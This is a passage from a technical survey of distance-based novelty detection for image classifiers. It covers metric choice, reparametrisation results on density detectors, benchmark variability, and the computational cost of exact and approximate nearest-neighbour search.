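These gains measure how well distance predicts classification errors. A separate test measured novelty detection, treating ImageNet images as familiar and images from ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects from odd angles and in unusual places, as novel. DINOv2 distance reached an AUROC of 85.1%, while the energy score of a ResNet-101 reached 90.0%. On ImageNet-V2, both were at about 59%, as one might expect for new photographs of the same categories. The two scores came from different networks, so the gap on ObjectNet could be due to the features as much as to the use of distance.

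## Choosing a metric without knowing what will be novel

An engineer with a sample of the novel inputs could try every candidate metric on it and keep the one that worked best. Without such a sample, the engineer has no neutral metric to use instead. Two mathematical results show that no metric treats all differences between images alike, so any choice favours some kinds of novelty over others.

### Counting every property equally

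Satosi Watanabe's 1969 ugly duckling theorem is about objects with yes-or-no properties. If the properties are "striped" and "round", a striped ball differs from a striped box in one property and from a plain box in two, so it seems more similar to the striped box.

But "striped or round" is also a property, and so is "striped or round but not both". Two basic properties allow four kinds of object, and a property can be true or false of each kind, which makes $2^4=16$ possible properties. Any two different kinds of object agree on exactly eight of the 16. So if every property counts equally, the striped ball is as similar to the plain box as to the striped box. By the same argument, an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

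It is sensible to exclude "striped or round but not both" as artificial, but doing so is a judgement about which differences matter. Without some such judgement, any two distinct objects are as similar as any other two. The theorem shows only that logic alone can't determine how much weight each difference gets, not that all judgements are equally good. Choosing pixel distance means giving every pixel the same weight, and choosing Mahalanobis distance means giving every direction the same weight after dividing by the data's spread along it.

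### Changing the coordinates

The other result concerns measurements on a continuous scale. Suppose a factory's reference set holds two steel balls, with diameters of 1 mm and 10 mm. In millimetres, a new 2 mm ball is 1 from its nearest reference and a new 14 mm ball is 4 from its nearest, so the larger ball is more novel. If the factory instead records the natural logarithm of the diameter, which contains the same information, the distances are 0.69 and 0.34, and the smaller ball is more novel.

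Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, study this problem for detectors that flag inputs of low probability density. If an invertible function $f$ changes the coordinates, the density at a point becomes

$$p_{f(X)}(f(x))=\frac{p_X(x)}{|J_f(x)|},$$

where $|J_f(x)|$ is the factor by which $f$ expands volume around $x$. Stretching a region lowers its density and squeezing it raises the density, although the data are the same. In one dimension, replacing each value by the share of the data below it gives a uniform distribution, in which no value is less probable than any other.

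A change of coordinates $f$ can provably produce almost any ranking of points by density. Given a continuous score $s(x)$ that never falls below some positive number, $f$ can leave every coordinate alone except the last and stretch that one by the factor $p_X(x)/s(x)$ at each point. The density at $f(x)$ is then $p_X(x)$ divided by this factor, which is $s(x)$. So a suitable $f$ can give the most ordinary images the lowest density.

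Requiring the features to follow a fixed distribution, such as the standard Gaussian used in some networks, doesn't help either. Le Lan and Dinh prove that in two or more dimensions, for any familiar point and novel point, an invertible map can swap their densities and leave the overall distribution unchanged. After a preliminary step, the map rotates points around the midpoint between the two, by an angle that shrinks to zero farther out.

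They also give an example in which they generated 15,625 pixels, almost all of them nearly black, with about one in a thousand white and one in ten thousand a particular dark grey. A density detector flags only the dark grey pixels, although a person would pick out the white ones as anomalies. The white pixels all fall within one brightness level of each other, while the nearly black ones are spread over a volume a thousand times larger, so the two groups have the same density.

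These results about densities also matter for neighbour distances, because when $k/n$ is small, the distance to the $k$-th neighbour is large where the estimated density is low. With $k=1$, a white pixel and a black one would both be a fraction of a brightness level from their nearest neighbour. With $k=50$, the white pixels would stand out, because there are only about sixteen of them and their fiftieth neighbour is more than 400 levels away. A larger $k$ can therefore recover some of the information that density loses, but the distance of 400 levels still depends on the choice of coordinates.

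Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that people rarely choose coordinates to fool a detector, but point out that ordinary coordinates also result from decisions made for other purposes, such as how a manufacturer tunes a camera sensor or how far a dataset's creators shrink the images. Their theorems show that nothing guarantees pixels or network features are good coordinates, even with unlimited data and a perfect density estimate, though they don't show that these coordinates are bad.

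One remedy is to compare two densities. If $p_{\text{bg}}$ is the density of some background collection, the ratio $p_X(x)/p_{\text{bg}}(x)$ does not depend on the coordinates, because a change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor. A nearest-neighbour version could divide the distance to the $k$-th nearest familiar reference by the distance to the $k$-th nearest background image, although the factors only cancel if both distances are small. Choosing the background amounts to guessing how novel examples are distributed. Le Lan and Dinh point out that plain density scoring also involves such a guess, because it is equivalent to using a uniform background.

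### What the optimality theorem assumes

Sun and colleagues' theorem, outlined in the first section, appears to justify the neighbour rule without any knowledge of the novel inputs. The rule matches an estimated Bayes classifier, which accepts an input if its estimated probability of being familiar is at least a required value $q$.

As a reminder, Sun and colleagues assume that novel examples have a constant density $c_0$ wherever the familiar density $p$ is below a cut-off, and never occur elsewhere. If $\varepsilon$ is the share of novel inputs, an input below the cut-off passes only if

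$$p\ \ge\ \frac{q\,\varepsilon\,c_0}{(1-q)(1-\varepsilon)} .$$

They set the cut-off at the value on the right. Every input below it fails, and every input above it passes, because no novel examples occur there. For instance, if 10% of inputs are novel and $q=0.5$, the cut-off is $c_0/9$. Replacing $p$ with its neighbour estimate turns the cut-off into a threshold on $r_k$.

The proof is correct, but whether a spread is even depends on the coordinates. For the steel balls, an argument of the same form would show that the neighbour rule is optimal on either scale, millimetres or logarithms, if the spread is assumed to be even on that scale. So the theorem gives no basis for choosing between the two scales, or between two networks.

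An even spread is also implausible for the features in these experiments. Sun and colleagues place the normalised vectors on a sphere in 2,048 dimensions. The features of a ResNet are averages of numbers that cannot be negative, so every image lands in the part of the sphere where all coordinates are zero or more, which is a fraction $2^{-2048}$ of the whole. There is no particular reason why novel photographs should be evenly spread within that part either. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that universal novelty is difficult to simulate, and approximate it with a varied but finite collection of datasets.

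The match is also with an estimated classifier, so it is only as good as the density estimate. The cited error bound contains the term $(k/n)^{1/(m-1)}$, where $m$ is the number of features. For $m=2{,}048$, halving this term requires dividing $k/n$ by $2^{2047}$. A lower intrinsic dimension would reduce the error, but the theorem as stated does not use it.

### Whether the task settles the weights

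In practice, the task is usually the best guide to choosing a metric, because it helps determine which differences matter. A detector for an animal classifier, for example, should react to an unfamiliar animal and ignore the lighting, so it has little need for a neutral metric. But the task still leaves much of the choice of metric undecided.

First, people may want different things from a detector on the same task. Suppose a hospital buys a new X-ray scanner. The new scanner is irrelevant to a doctor who wants warnings about diseases missing from the training data, but it may be the most important change for an engineer who wants to know whether the classifier is still accurate. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 scores and found that the best ones depended on the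 aim. Scores based on the classifier's output probabilities were best at finding misclassified familiar images. For detecting images from other datasets, the best scores were mostly of other kinds, including several that use distances or directions in feature space.

Second, the labels cover only differences between the known categories, so feature collapse can remove whatever sets a new animal apart.

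A larger, general-purpose network may keep that information, but it also produces many features that the task doesn't need, and these can hide novelty, as the irrelevant coordinates did in Zimek and colleagues' experiment. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to remove the surplus with principal component analysis, keeping the directions in which the training features vary most. On convolutional networks, this improved the Mahalanobis score in 50 of 64 comparisons, but the score was still not in the best-performing group.

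The directions in which familiar images vary little may be the ones that reveal novel images. Janiak and colleagues computed Mahalanobis scores from only some of the directions. For a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 categories, the best detection came mainly from the directions with the least variation, which filtering by variance would have removed. We may know from the task that lighting or camera noise doesn't matter, but we don't know which of the 2,048 unnamed features record them.

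### Substitutes for novel examples

Since theory doesn't settle the choice, people test candidate metrics on stand-ins for the novel inputs. They can make *synthetic outliers* by altering familiar images. For a production line, an engineer could paint small cracks onto held-out pictures, and also make copies that are slightly brighter or shifted. A suitable metric gives the cracked pictures higher scores than the brightened and shifted ones. To build this test, the engineer has to write down which differences should count, which choosing a metric requires anyway.

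A metric may do well on painted cracks but miss real ones, or miss a kind of defect that nobody thought to paint. Outliers that are too easy, such as pure noise among photographs, don't help in choosing a metric because many metrics can detect them. Validation is more reliable for choosing a single setting such as $k$. Sun and colleagues used a validation method from earlier work on outliers to choose $k$ from ten values between 1 and 5,000. For ImageNet, the value they chose also did best on the real test sets.

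Another option is to treat some of the known classes as novel. With ten classes, one can train on eight, measure how well each metric detects the other two, and repeat with different pairs. The held-out images are real photographs, so this test is more realistic than one that uses painted cracks. However, it takes a lot of compute because the network has to be retrained for each split. Removing the two classes only from the reference set would give misleadingly good results, since the network would already have learned to tell them apart from the rest.

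Held-out classes come from the same source as the training data, and usually the same kinds of camera, so they differ from it mainly in category. Testing on them therefore favours metrics that are sensitive to category and reveals little about how well a metric would detect the changes caused by a fogged lens or a new scanner. The results also depend on which classes are held out, because some, such as cars and lorries, resemble each other.

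If several kinds of novelty are plausible, a detector can use several metrics and flag an input when any score is too high. Each threshold then has to be higher than it would be for a single metric, to keep the same overall rate of false alarms. If five metrics each flag 5% of familiar images independently, together they flag about 23%. Setting each to flag 1% keeps the total at 5% or less, but each metric then misses more of the novel images it was chosen to catch.

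### Choosing from familiar data alone

It would be more convenient to choose a metric by measuring only the familiar features. Janiak and colleagues tried this for one decision, how much to normalise the feature vectors before computing a Mahalanobis distance. They replace each vector $z$ by

$$\phi_\beta(z)=\frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert^{\beta}},$$

which keeps its direction and changes its length to $\lVert z\rVert^{1-\beta}$. With $\beta=0$ the vector stays as it is, and with $\beta=1$ this is ordinary normalisation. Two vectors of length 4 and 16 become 2 and 4 with $\beta=0.5$, and both become 1 with $\beta=1$. Negative values exaggerate the difference in length, and values above 1 reverse it, so that the longer vector becomes the shorter one.

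To choose $\beta$ for a network, they compute two quantities on held-out training images for each value of $\beta$ from $-2$ to 2. One is the average local intrinsic dimension, $m(\beta)$. The other, $|s(\beta)|$, measures how fast the variance within classes falls from one direction to the next. To compute it, they sort the variances from largest to smallest, fit a straight line to their logarithms, and take the line's steepness. They then plot the product $m(\beta)\,|s(\beta)|$ against $\beta$ and pick its most pronounced turning point, ignoring the two ends of the range.

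The turning point is usually a maximum, which is surprising because networks with a lower product tended to detect novelty better. Janiak and colleagues note that a trend across networks need not give the best setting within one network. To explain why the product should work, they study how much the logarithm of the detection score varies among familiar images. A formula based on similar measurements tracked this variation only moderately as $\beta$ changed, with a median rank correlation of about 0.54, and the agreement differed greatly between networks. The rule is therefore best judged by its detection results.

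They tested it on networks trained on ImageNet, with novel images from five collections. The first two columns of results below cover the twelve networks in their main comparison. The other two cover 21 networks, and the last column shows results on only one collection, NINCO. All figures are FPR95.

| Score | Average, 12 networks | Best and worst of the 12 | Average, 21 networks | NINCO only, 21 networks |
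|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 52.7% | 44.8% to 58.1% | 51.6% | 55.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 40.1% | 30.1% to 50.0% | 42.3% | 49.3% |
| ViM | 38.2% | 25.0% to 53.0% | 37.7% | 51.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 37.2% | 25.3% to 45.7% | 40.4% | 46.5% |
| Mahalanobis, normalised ($\beta=1$) | 36.0% | 27.1% to 45.4% | 37.6% | 45.0% |
| Mahalanobis, $\beta$ from familiar data | 35.3% | 25.3% to 45.5% | 37.2% | 44.5% |

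(ViM combines the classifier's category scores with the length of the part of a feature vector that lies outside the main directions of the training data.)

On the twelve networks, choosing $\beta$ from familiar data lowered the average by 1.9 points compared with leaving the features unscaled, and by 0.7 points compared with ordinary normalisation. It beat both on seven of the twelve. Most of the advantage over normalisation comes from two vision transformers trained on ImageNet-21k before ImageNet. Normalisation made both about three points worse, while choosing $\beta$ gave almost exactly the same results as the unscaled features. The method may therefore help mainly by avoiding normalisation where it does harm.

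The advantage disappears on the nine additional networks, where the average was 39.8% with the chosen $\beta$ and 39.9% with ordinary normalisation. For the largest EVA-02 network, the rule did worse than leaving the features unscaled (40.2% against 37.0%). Normalising every time would lose very little on average.

For a given network, a rule that uses only familiar data must choose the same $\beta$ for every collection of novel images, but the best $\beta$ differed between collections as well as between networks. Knowledge of novel images also enters the rule indirectly. Janiak and colleagues chose the product of intrinsic dimension and steepness because it tracked detection performance across networks, which they could only discover by testing on novel images.

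The choice of network made far more difference than the choice of $\beta$. Across networks, the results for nearest neighbours alone ranged over 20 points, while the averages of the four neighbour and Mahalanobis scores were within five points of each other. Differences in training data probably explain part of the range across networks. With nearest neighbours, the DeiT3 network trained only on ImageNet had an FPR95 of 47.5%, and a version trained first on ImageNet-21k had 37.0%. ImageNet-21k has so many categories that it may well include some of the supposedly novel ones, so this gain might not carry over to objects new to both versions.

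Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used measurements on familiar data to make a broader choice, among 22 scores. Their measurements describe *neural collapse*, the tendency of a well-trained classifier's features to gather tightly around their class means while the means spread out evenly. They trained a simple statistical model on one convolutional architecture, VGG-13, to predict from eight such measurements which scores would be competitive, then applied it to another, ResNet-18.

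For each ResNet-18 network, the model recommended a shortlist of about eight scores. The gap between the best score on the shortlist and the best of all 22 was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for any single fixed score. This comparison favors the shortlist, because eight scores have more chances to include a good one, and the user still has to pick one of the eight. Compared with random lists of the same size, the shortlists reduced the gap by about 36% for novel images near the training data or at a middle distance, and 65% for far ones. On a separate set of 47 ImageNet models, and on vision transformers, the shortlists did about as well as random ones. So far, the method works only between closely related convolutional networks.

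### How far benchmarks can settle the choice

One problem with choosing whichever metric does best on published tests is that test images labelled as novel sometimes contain familiar objects. Suppose 20% of them do. A detector that separated familiar objects from novel ones perfectly, with its threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, would accept 95% of that 20%, giving it an FPR95 of 19%. A worse detector that reacted to the style of the photographs instead of the objects could get a lower FPR95 and look better.

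Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein addressed this problem in 2023 with NINCO, a test set for ImageNet models. They inspected the images by hand to remove those containing familiar objects. In Janiak and colleagues' results, ViM is almost five points ahead of nearest neighbours on the average of all five collections, but two points behind on NINCO alone. The three Mahalanobis versions keep their order. NINCO also contains different categories from the other collections, so cleaner labels may not be the only reason ViM and nearest neighbours change places.

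The ranking of metrics also depends on the kind of novelty. Sun and colleagues trained a standard network on CIFAR-10 and compared neighbour distance with Mahalanobis distance. Mahalanobis distance did much better on house numbers, with an FPR95 of 9.2% against 28.0%, but much worse on photographs of places, with 83.5% against 47.8%. Averaged over the test sets, neighbour distance did better (29.2% against 37.9%), but a different mix of test sets could have reversed that result.

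The two groups disagree even about vision transformers. On Sun and colleagues' transformer, Mahalanobis distance had an average FPR95 of 63.2%, against 38.0% for neighbour distance. Janiak and colleagues found normalised Mahalanobis distance better than nearest neighbours on all twelve of their transformers. The test sets explain part of this, since Sun and colleagues included two large collections of scenes on which Mahalanobis distance did very badly. But they can't easily explain all of it, because the results also differ on images of textures, which both groups used. Mahalanobis distance wrongly accepted 70.5% of these in Sun and colleagues' experiment, but only 31.9% with a similar transformer in Janiak and colleagues' experiment. Differences in training the networks or computing the distance can evidently matter as much as the choice of metric.

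OpenOOD, a widely used suite of tests, reports near and far novelty separately. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier credit it with showing that the best detector varies between benchmarks. They also describe a study in which Krumpl and colleagues compared 21 detectors on 56 versions of one ImageNet network, each trained differently, and found that no detector was best for every version.

In their own experiments, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier varied the network, the training method and the dataset together. On VGG-13 networks, scores computed from the classifier's raw outputs performed best for near novelty, while scores that use the geometry of the features became more competitive as the novel images got farther from the training data. This pattern did not appear on fine-tuned vision transformers, where scores that measure the error in reconstructing a feature vector from the main directions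 of the training data were among the best at every distance. These results show how unstable the rankings are, but they don't show where the plain $k$-th neighbour distance would rank, because it was not one of the 22 scores tested.

A benchmark is therefore most useful when its network and novel images both resemble those in the intended use. Judging whether the novel images do also requires a metric. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier sorted their test sets into near, middle and far by distances between features from CLIP, a network trained on images with their captions. Images of house numbers were in the middle group for CIFAR-10 and the far group for TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Three versions of CLIP largely agreed on the order of the datasets, but Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier warn that CLIP may be less reliable for closely related categories, such as variants of aircraft,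 and for industrial defects, such as a scratch on a known part.

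## The cost of comparing with every training example

A neighbour-based detector computes and stores the $d$ features of each of its $n$ reference images only once, but it must run the network and compare vectors for every new image. If the features come from the classifier that the detector protects, the network has to run anyway, so the comparison is the only extra work.

Kazanskii and Kasianov timed these steps separately on the processor of an Apple laptop. DINOv2 took 0.050 seconds to turn one image into 768 features, and the database took another 0.005 seconds to store them. At that rate, preparing the ImageNet training set takes almost 20 hours. Finding the neighbours of a new image took only 0.003 seconds, but this was an approximate search, which looks at a small part of the reference set, whereas an exact search has to cover all of it.

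### Arithmetic and storage

The squared distance between a new vector $x$ and a reference $y$ is

$$\lVert x-y\rVert^2=\lVert x\rVert^2+\lVert y\rVert^2-2\,x\cdot y .$$

A program can compute the squared lengths of the references in advance. For each new image, it then needs only one dot product per reference, which takes $d$ multiply-adds. Comparing one image with the whole reference set therefore takes about $n\times d$ multiply-adds, and the stored references contain $n\times d$ numbers. Sun and colleagues found that changing $k$ had no significant effect on speed for values below 1,000.

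The table assumes four bytes per number.

| Reference set | Numbers per image | Multiply-adds per new image | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (50,000 images), ResNet-18 features | 512 | 26 million | 0.1 GB |
| ImageNet (1,281,167 images), DINOv2 features | 768 | 1.0 billion | 3.9 GB |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 features | 2,048 | 2.6 billion | 10.5 GB |
| ImageNet, colour pixels at 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 193 billion | 771 GB |
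| One billion images, ResNet-50 features | 2,048 | 2.0 trillion | 8.2 TB |

For comparison, one pass of an image through ResNet-50 takes roughly 4 billion multiply-adds. An exact search of all the ImageNet features adds about two thirds to that, which many users could accept. Searching raw pixels takes nearly 50 times as much arithmetic as the network, and searching a billion feature vectors takes about 500 times as much.

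Detectors for small defects need a lot of computation even with far fewer images, because they store a vector for every patch. Suppose a network divides each image into 256 patches with 768 features each. Then 100 reference images produce 25,600 stored vectors, and each of the 256 vectors from a new image is compared with all of them. This takes 5 billion multiply-adds, about twice as many as searching all of ImageNet with one ResNet-50 vector per image.

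### Measured times

Sun and colleagues measured the time per image for their ImageNet detectors. Scoring an image by the classifier's highest class probability took 7.04 ms, nearly all of which must be spent running the network. Adding an exact search of the full training set with Faiss, a library for finding nearest neighbours, brought the total to 10.31 ms, 46% more. Scoring by Mahalanobis distance took 35.83 ms.

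The last figure looks odd, because the Mahalanobis detector compares an image with 1,000 class means instead of 1.28 million references. But each comparison can be expensive. For a class mean $\mu_c$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the squared distance is

$$(x-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu_c),$$

and a program that evaluates this formula separately for each class multiplies by a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix 1,000 times. That comes to 4.2 billion multiply-adds, which is more than the neighbour search needs.

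If all classes share one covariance matrix, most of this work is unnecessary. The program can transform the class means in advance so that the Mahalanobis distance becomes a Euclidean distance. Each new vector then needs one transformation and a comparison with each of the 1,000 class means, about 6 million multiply-adds. The shortcut doesn't work if every class has its own covariance matrix, and 1,000 such matrices would take up 16.8 GB, more than the reference set.

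Sun and colleagues do not explain the slow time or name their hardware. Another possible cause is that the original Mahalanobis detector slightly alters each image before scoring it, which requires extra passes through the network. Kazanskii and Kasianov found that their version of the Mahalanobis score added almost no time, so the 35.83 ms is probably not inherent to the method.

Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) give more recent timings in *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring*. Their program rotates, stretches and shears an image to make its novelty score as low as possible, then passes the result to a classifier. It can compute the score about 60 times per image, so a slow score would be a serious problem. They ran it on an RTX 5080, a consumer graphics card, and compared an exact neighbour search with the energy score.

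| Data | Time per image with the energy score | Extra time for neighbours | Extra time for Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.89 ms | 26% | 5% |
| Handwritten characters (EMNIST) | 0.90 ms | 21% | 40% |
| Sketches (TU Berlin) | 5.82 ms | 6% | 3% |
| 3D point clouds (ModelNet10) | 35.84 ms | 4% | 5% |

The percentage overhead is largest where the network is fastest. On MNIST, the neighbour search added only about 0.2 ms for the whole series of evaluations. The increase in memory use was more noticeable, from 18.7 MB for the network alone to 229.7 MB with its reference vectors, even though Lindner and colleagues stored the vectors at two bytes per number.

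They also tested a neighbour score on photographs and measured less than 5% extra time. But the reference set contained only about 86,000 ImageNet images, a fifteenth of the full training set. The score used only distances to references in the predicted class, but the program computed distances to references in every class and discarded the rest. Computing only the distances it needed would cut the comparisons by a factor of about 1,000, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes.

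### Batches and graphics processors

Counting multiply-adds can underestimate the running time, because a processor may spend more time fetching numbers from memory than multiplying them. For example, a graphics processor (GPU) that reads 1,000 GB per second and performs 20 trillion multiply-adds per second would take 0.13 ms to do the arithmetic for comparing one new image with the 2,048-feature ImageNet store, but 10.5 ms to read the store.

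If 100 new images arrive together, the GPU can fetch each reference vector once and use it for all 100. Reading the vectors still takes 10.5 ms and the arithmetic takes 13 ms, but the two can overlap. The batch therefore takes about 13 ms, or 0.13 ms per image, which is about 80 times faster than processing the images one at a time.

Sun and colleagues' search added 3.27 ms per image. Reading 10.5 GB in that time would require a memory bandwidth of 3,200 GB per second, which was beyond most hardware in 2022, so they probably searched in batches. Lindner and colleagues used batches of 128 on MNIST. Their neighbour search added 63% to the arithmetic for a batch but only 26% to the running time, perhaps because comparing a batch with the reference set is one large matrix multiplication, which GPUs do efficiently.

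Batching suits a website that receives thousands of uploads per second. It is less useful for a camera on a vehicle, which has to check each frame before the next one arrives. The store also has to fit in memory. The 8.2 TB for a billion images would fill more than a hundred 80 GB GPUs, and reading it from a disk at 5 GB per second would take 27 minutes per batch.

### Comparing the training set with itself

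Several methods from earlier sections need the neighbours of every reference as well as those of new inputs. The local outlier factor uses the references' neighbours to compute densities, and Bergman and colleagues used them to discard suspicious training images. Comparing every reference with every other takes about $n^2\times d$ multiply-adds, or half as many if the program computes each pair only once.

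For the 2,048-feature ImageNet store, the full count is $3.4\times10^{15}$. The GPU in the example would finish in under three minutes, so quadratic growth is not a problem at this size. A store of a billion images would be 780 times as large but require about 600,000 times as much arithmetic, which would take the same GPU more than three years.

### Tree indexes

In two or three dimensions, a detector can use a tree to find the exact nearest neighbours without looking at every reference. To build a k-d tree, a program splits the references in half at the median of one coordinate, splits each half at the median of another, and continues until each box holds only a few points. Splitting a million points until each box holds one takes about 20 levels.

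To search the tree, the program goes down to the box that contains the new vector and finds the closest reference there. It then works back up, skipping any box whose nearest edge is farther from the new vector than the closest reference found so far, because nothing in that box can be closer. In low dimensions, this lets the program skip nearly all of the tree.

In high dimensions, dividing the space into boxes lets a search skip very few training examples. Weber, Schek and Blott (1998), in *A Quantitative Analysis and Performance Study for Similarity-Search Methods in High-Dimensional Spaces*, analysed this for points spread uniformly in a unit cube. Splitting each of 100 coordinates once would create about $10^{30}$ boxes, nearly all of them empty with a million points. Keeping 100 points in each box allows only about 14 splits, so each box is half as wide as the cube in 14 directions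 and spans its full width in the other 86.

Every point in the cube is then within $\tfrac12\sqrt{14}\approx1.9$ of every box. Adding coordinates doesn't change this limit, but it increases the distance to the nearest neighbour. In 100 dimensions, the nearest of a million points is typically well over 2 away, so the program cannot rule out any of the boxes. Weber and colleagues found that above about 60 dimensions, this kind of index reads the entire dataset, even when the dataset is very large.

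Other trees, which fit their boxes or spheres to the data, become slower than a plain scan much sooner, at around ten dimensions. The comparison assumes the data are on a disk, where reading blocks in order is about five times as fast per block as reading them out of order. An index therefore has to skip at least 80% of the blocks to be worthwhile. Weber and colleagues also proposed a faster exact scan, which first reads a coarse, compressed copy of each vector and fetches the full vector only if the copy can't rule it out as a neighbour.

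Trees that use the triangle inequality have the same trouble. Suppose a program has stored the distance from every reference $y$ to a fixed point $p$. A new vector $x$ must then satisfy

$$d(x,y)\ \ge\ |d(x,p)-d(y,p)| .$$

In the earlier example with 2,048 Gaussian coordinates, nearly all distances were between 61 and 67. If $x$ is 64 from $p$ and $y$ is 67 from $p$, the triangle inequality shows only that $x$ and $y$ are at least 3 apart. The nearest reference is about 60 from $x$, so the program can't skip $y$.

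Real features are not uniformly distributed, and Weber and colleagues conjecture that the speed of tree search on them depends on a form of intrinsic dimension. Intrinsic dimension can still be high, though. Pope and colleagues estimated it at between 26 and 43 for ImageNet pixels. Trees are also slowest for novel inputs, because a novel input is far from its nearest reference and the program has to open more boxes within that distance.

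### Limits on faster exact search

There is evidence from complexity theory that no data structure can overcome the limits of trees in general. The evidence concerns the *orthogonal vectors problem*, which is to decide, given two lists of $n$ vectors of $d$ zeros and ones, whether some vector in the first list and some vector in the second have no 1 in the same position. The obvious method checks all $n^2$ pairs. Many theorists conjecture that if $d$ grows faster than $\log n$, no algorithm can lower the exponent below 2, even to 1.99. The conjecture follows from the strong exponential time hypothesis, an unproven but widely used assumption about the difficulty of logical satisfiability problems.

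A fast exact neighbour search would solve this problem too quickly. Turn every 0 in $a$ into a 1 and every 1 into a 0, and call the result $\bar a$. Then

$$\lVert \bar a-b\rVert^2=d-|a|-|b|+2\,(a\cdot b),$$

where $|a|$ is the number of ones in $a$, and $a\cdot b$ is the number of positions where both vectors have a 1. Now sort the second list into groups with equal $|b|$. Within a group, the vector nearest to $\bar a$ is the one that shares the fewest ones with $a$, and its distance shows whether that number is zero. There are at most $d+1$ groups, so about $n\times d$ neighbour searches settle the whole problem. If an index took a reasonable (polynomial) time to build and then answered each query in time proportional to $n^{0.99}$, the conjecture would be false.

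The bound concerns worst-case data and how search time grows with $n$, so it doesn't rule out a search that is always 100 times faster than a scan, or one that is fast on data of low intrinsic dimension. It also applies to the simpler question of whether any reference lies within a given radius, because the argument depends only on answering that question. But a detector mostly receives familiar images, for which this question can be much easier to answer.

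### Stopping early

A detector with a threshold $t$ accepts an image if its $k$-th nearest reference is within $t$. It can decide this without finding the $k$-th nearest reference. It can go through the references in random order, count those within $t$, and accept the image as soon as the count reaches $k$. If the count is still below $k$ after the detector has checked every reference, it flags the image. The decision is the same as with a full search.

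If $M$ of the references lie within the threshold $t$, the detector finds the $k$-th of them after about $k/M$ of the scan, on average. For ImageNet with $k=1{,}000$, an image with 8,000 references within the threshold needs about one eighth of the comparisons in a full scan.

The radius law from the first section gives a rough idea of how large $M$ is in $m$ intrinsic dimensions:

$$M\approx k\left(\frac{t}{r_k}\right)^m .$$

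With $m=20$, an image whose $k$-th neighbour distance is 1% below the threshold needs 82% of the full scan. At 10% below it needs 12%, and at 20% below it needs about 1%. High dimension helps here because a slightly larger radius contains many more references. The law assumes that the density is constant within the radius, so real savings may be quite different.

*Mining Distance Based Outliers in Near Linear Time* (Bay and Schwabacher, 2003) uses the same idea to find the most extreme outliers in a fixed dataset. The algorithm takes the examples in random order and keeps the closest neighbours found so far for each one. An example's score can only fall as the algorithm finds closer neighbours, so the algorithm drops the example once its score is below that of the weakest outlier on the current list. This cutoff rises as the algorithm finds more extreme outliers, so later examples are dropped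 sooner.

They ran this on six datasets, the largest of which had about five million records, looking for the top 30 outliers with $k=5$. Running time grew as $n$ to a power between 1.13 and 1.32, so ten times as much data took between 13 and 21 times as long. Comparing all pairs would take 100 times as long. In the worst case the algorithm still needs $n^2$ comparisons. Knorr and Ng had reported quadratic times for a similar nested loop without pruning or random order, and Ramaswamy and colleagues had reported them for one with pruning but not random order.

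Bay and Schwabacher explain the speed by considering a fixed cutoff, such as a detector uses. If a share $\pi$ of the data lies within the cutoff distance of an ordinary example, dropping that example takes at most $k/\pi$ comparisons on average, however large the dataset is.

Early stopping should save less work in novelty detection than in Bay and Schwabacher's outlier search. With only 30 outliers to find among millions of records, their cutoff was very high and almost every example dropped out quickly. A detector set to accept 95% of familiar images must scan the full reference set for the other 5%, and many more images will be close to the threshold. Sun and colleagues also increased $k$ in proportion to the size of the reference set, $n$. In that case $k/\pi$ grows with $n$ too, and early stopping saves a constant share of the work instead of making the amount of work independent of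 $n$. Finally, Bay and Schwabacher's data had at most 55 attributes, far fewer than the number of features in a modern network.

Suppose 1% of inputs are novel, the detector flags all of them along with 5% of the familiar ones, and accepted images take 12% of a full search on average. The average image then takes about 17% of a full search. Flagged images still get exact scores, because the detector has compared them with every training example, so a user can rank them by distance. For accepted images, the detector establishes only that the score is no higher than $t$. Computing an AUROC therefore requires running the full search on those images too.

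A detector can save more work by scanning the references of the predicted class first and going on to the others only if it has to, since a familiar cat should have most of its neighbours among the cats. It can also stop a single comparison once the partial distance exceeds the threshold, because a sum of squares never falls as coordinates are added. In the Gaussian example, a reference at the typical distance of 64 exceeds a threshold of 60 after about 88% of its coordinates, so stopping there saves only 12% of the arithmetic.

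Early stopping is less effective when images are processed in batches. In a batch of 100 images, about six will need the full scan, so the GPU still has to read the whole store. The program can compare the batch with, say, 10,000 references at a time and remove images as it accepts them, but this reduces the arithmetic much more than the reading. A detector that handles one image at a time avoids this problem, but any deadline must still allow time for a full scan, since a novel image always takes the longest.

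## Approximate nearest-neighbour search

An approximate search saves time by examining only part of the reference set, or a compressed copy of it, but it may miss some of the true nearest neighbours. Theorists usually describe the error by a factor $c$, where the search must return a reference at most $c$ times as far away as the nearest one. In practice, most people report *search recall*, the share of the true $k$ nearest neighbours that the search returns. A novelty detector needs only the distance to the $k$-th neighbour, so recall measures its accuracy indirectly.

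### Locality-sensitive hashing

Indyk and Motwani introduced locality-sensitive hashing (LSH) in 1998. It sorts references into buckets so that close references are likely to share one. A common version for Euclidean distance works like this:

1. Draw a random line through the feature space and cut it into segments of equal width.
2. Project every reference onto the line and note which segment it lands in.
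3. Do this for several lines, and file each reference in a table under its list of segments.
4. Build more tables in the same way, with new lines for each.

For a new image, the program looks up the matching bucket in every table and computes exact distances to the references it finds there.

Suppose the segments are 4 units wide. A reference at distance 1 from the new image lands in the same segment 80% of the time, and one at distance 2 does so 61% of the time. With ten lines per table, the chances of matching on all ten are 11% and 0.7%. A search of 20 tables then finds the closer reference 90% of the time and also examines 13% of the references at distance 2. With 20 lines per table and 200 tables, it still finds the closer one 90% of the time but examines only 1% of the farther ones. The 200 tables use more memory, 800 bytes per reference image if each entry takes four bytes.

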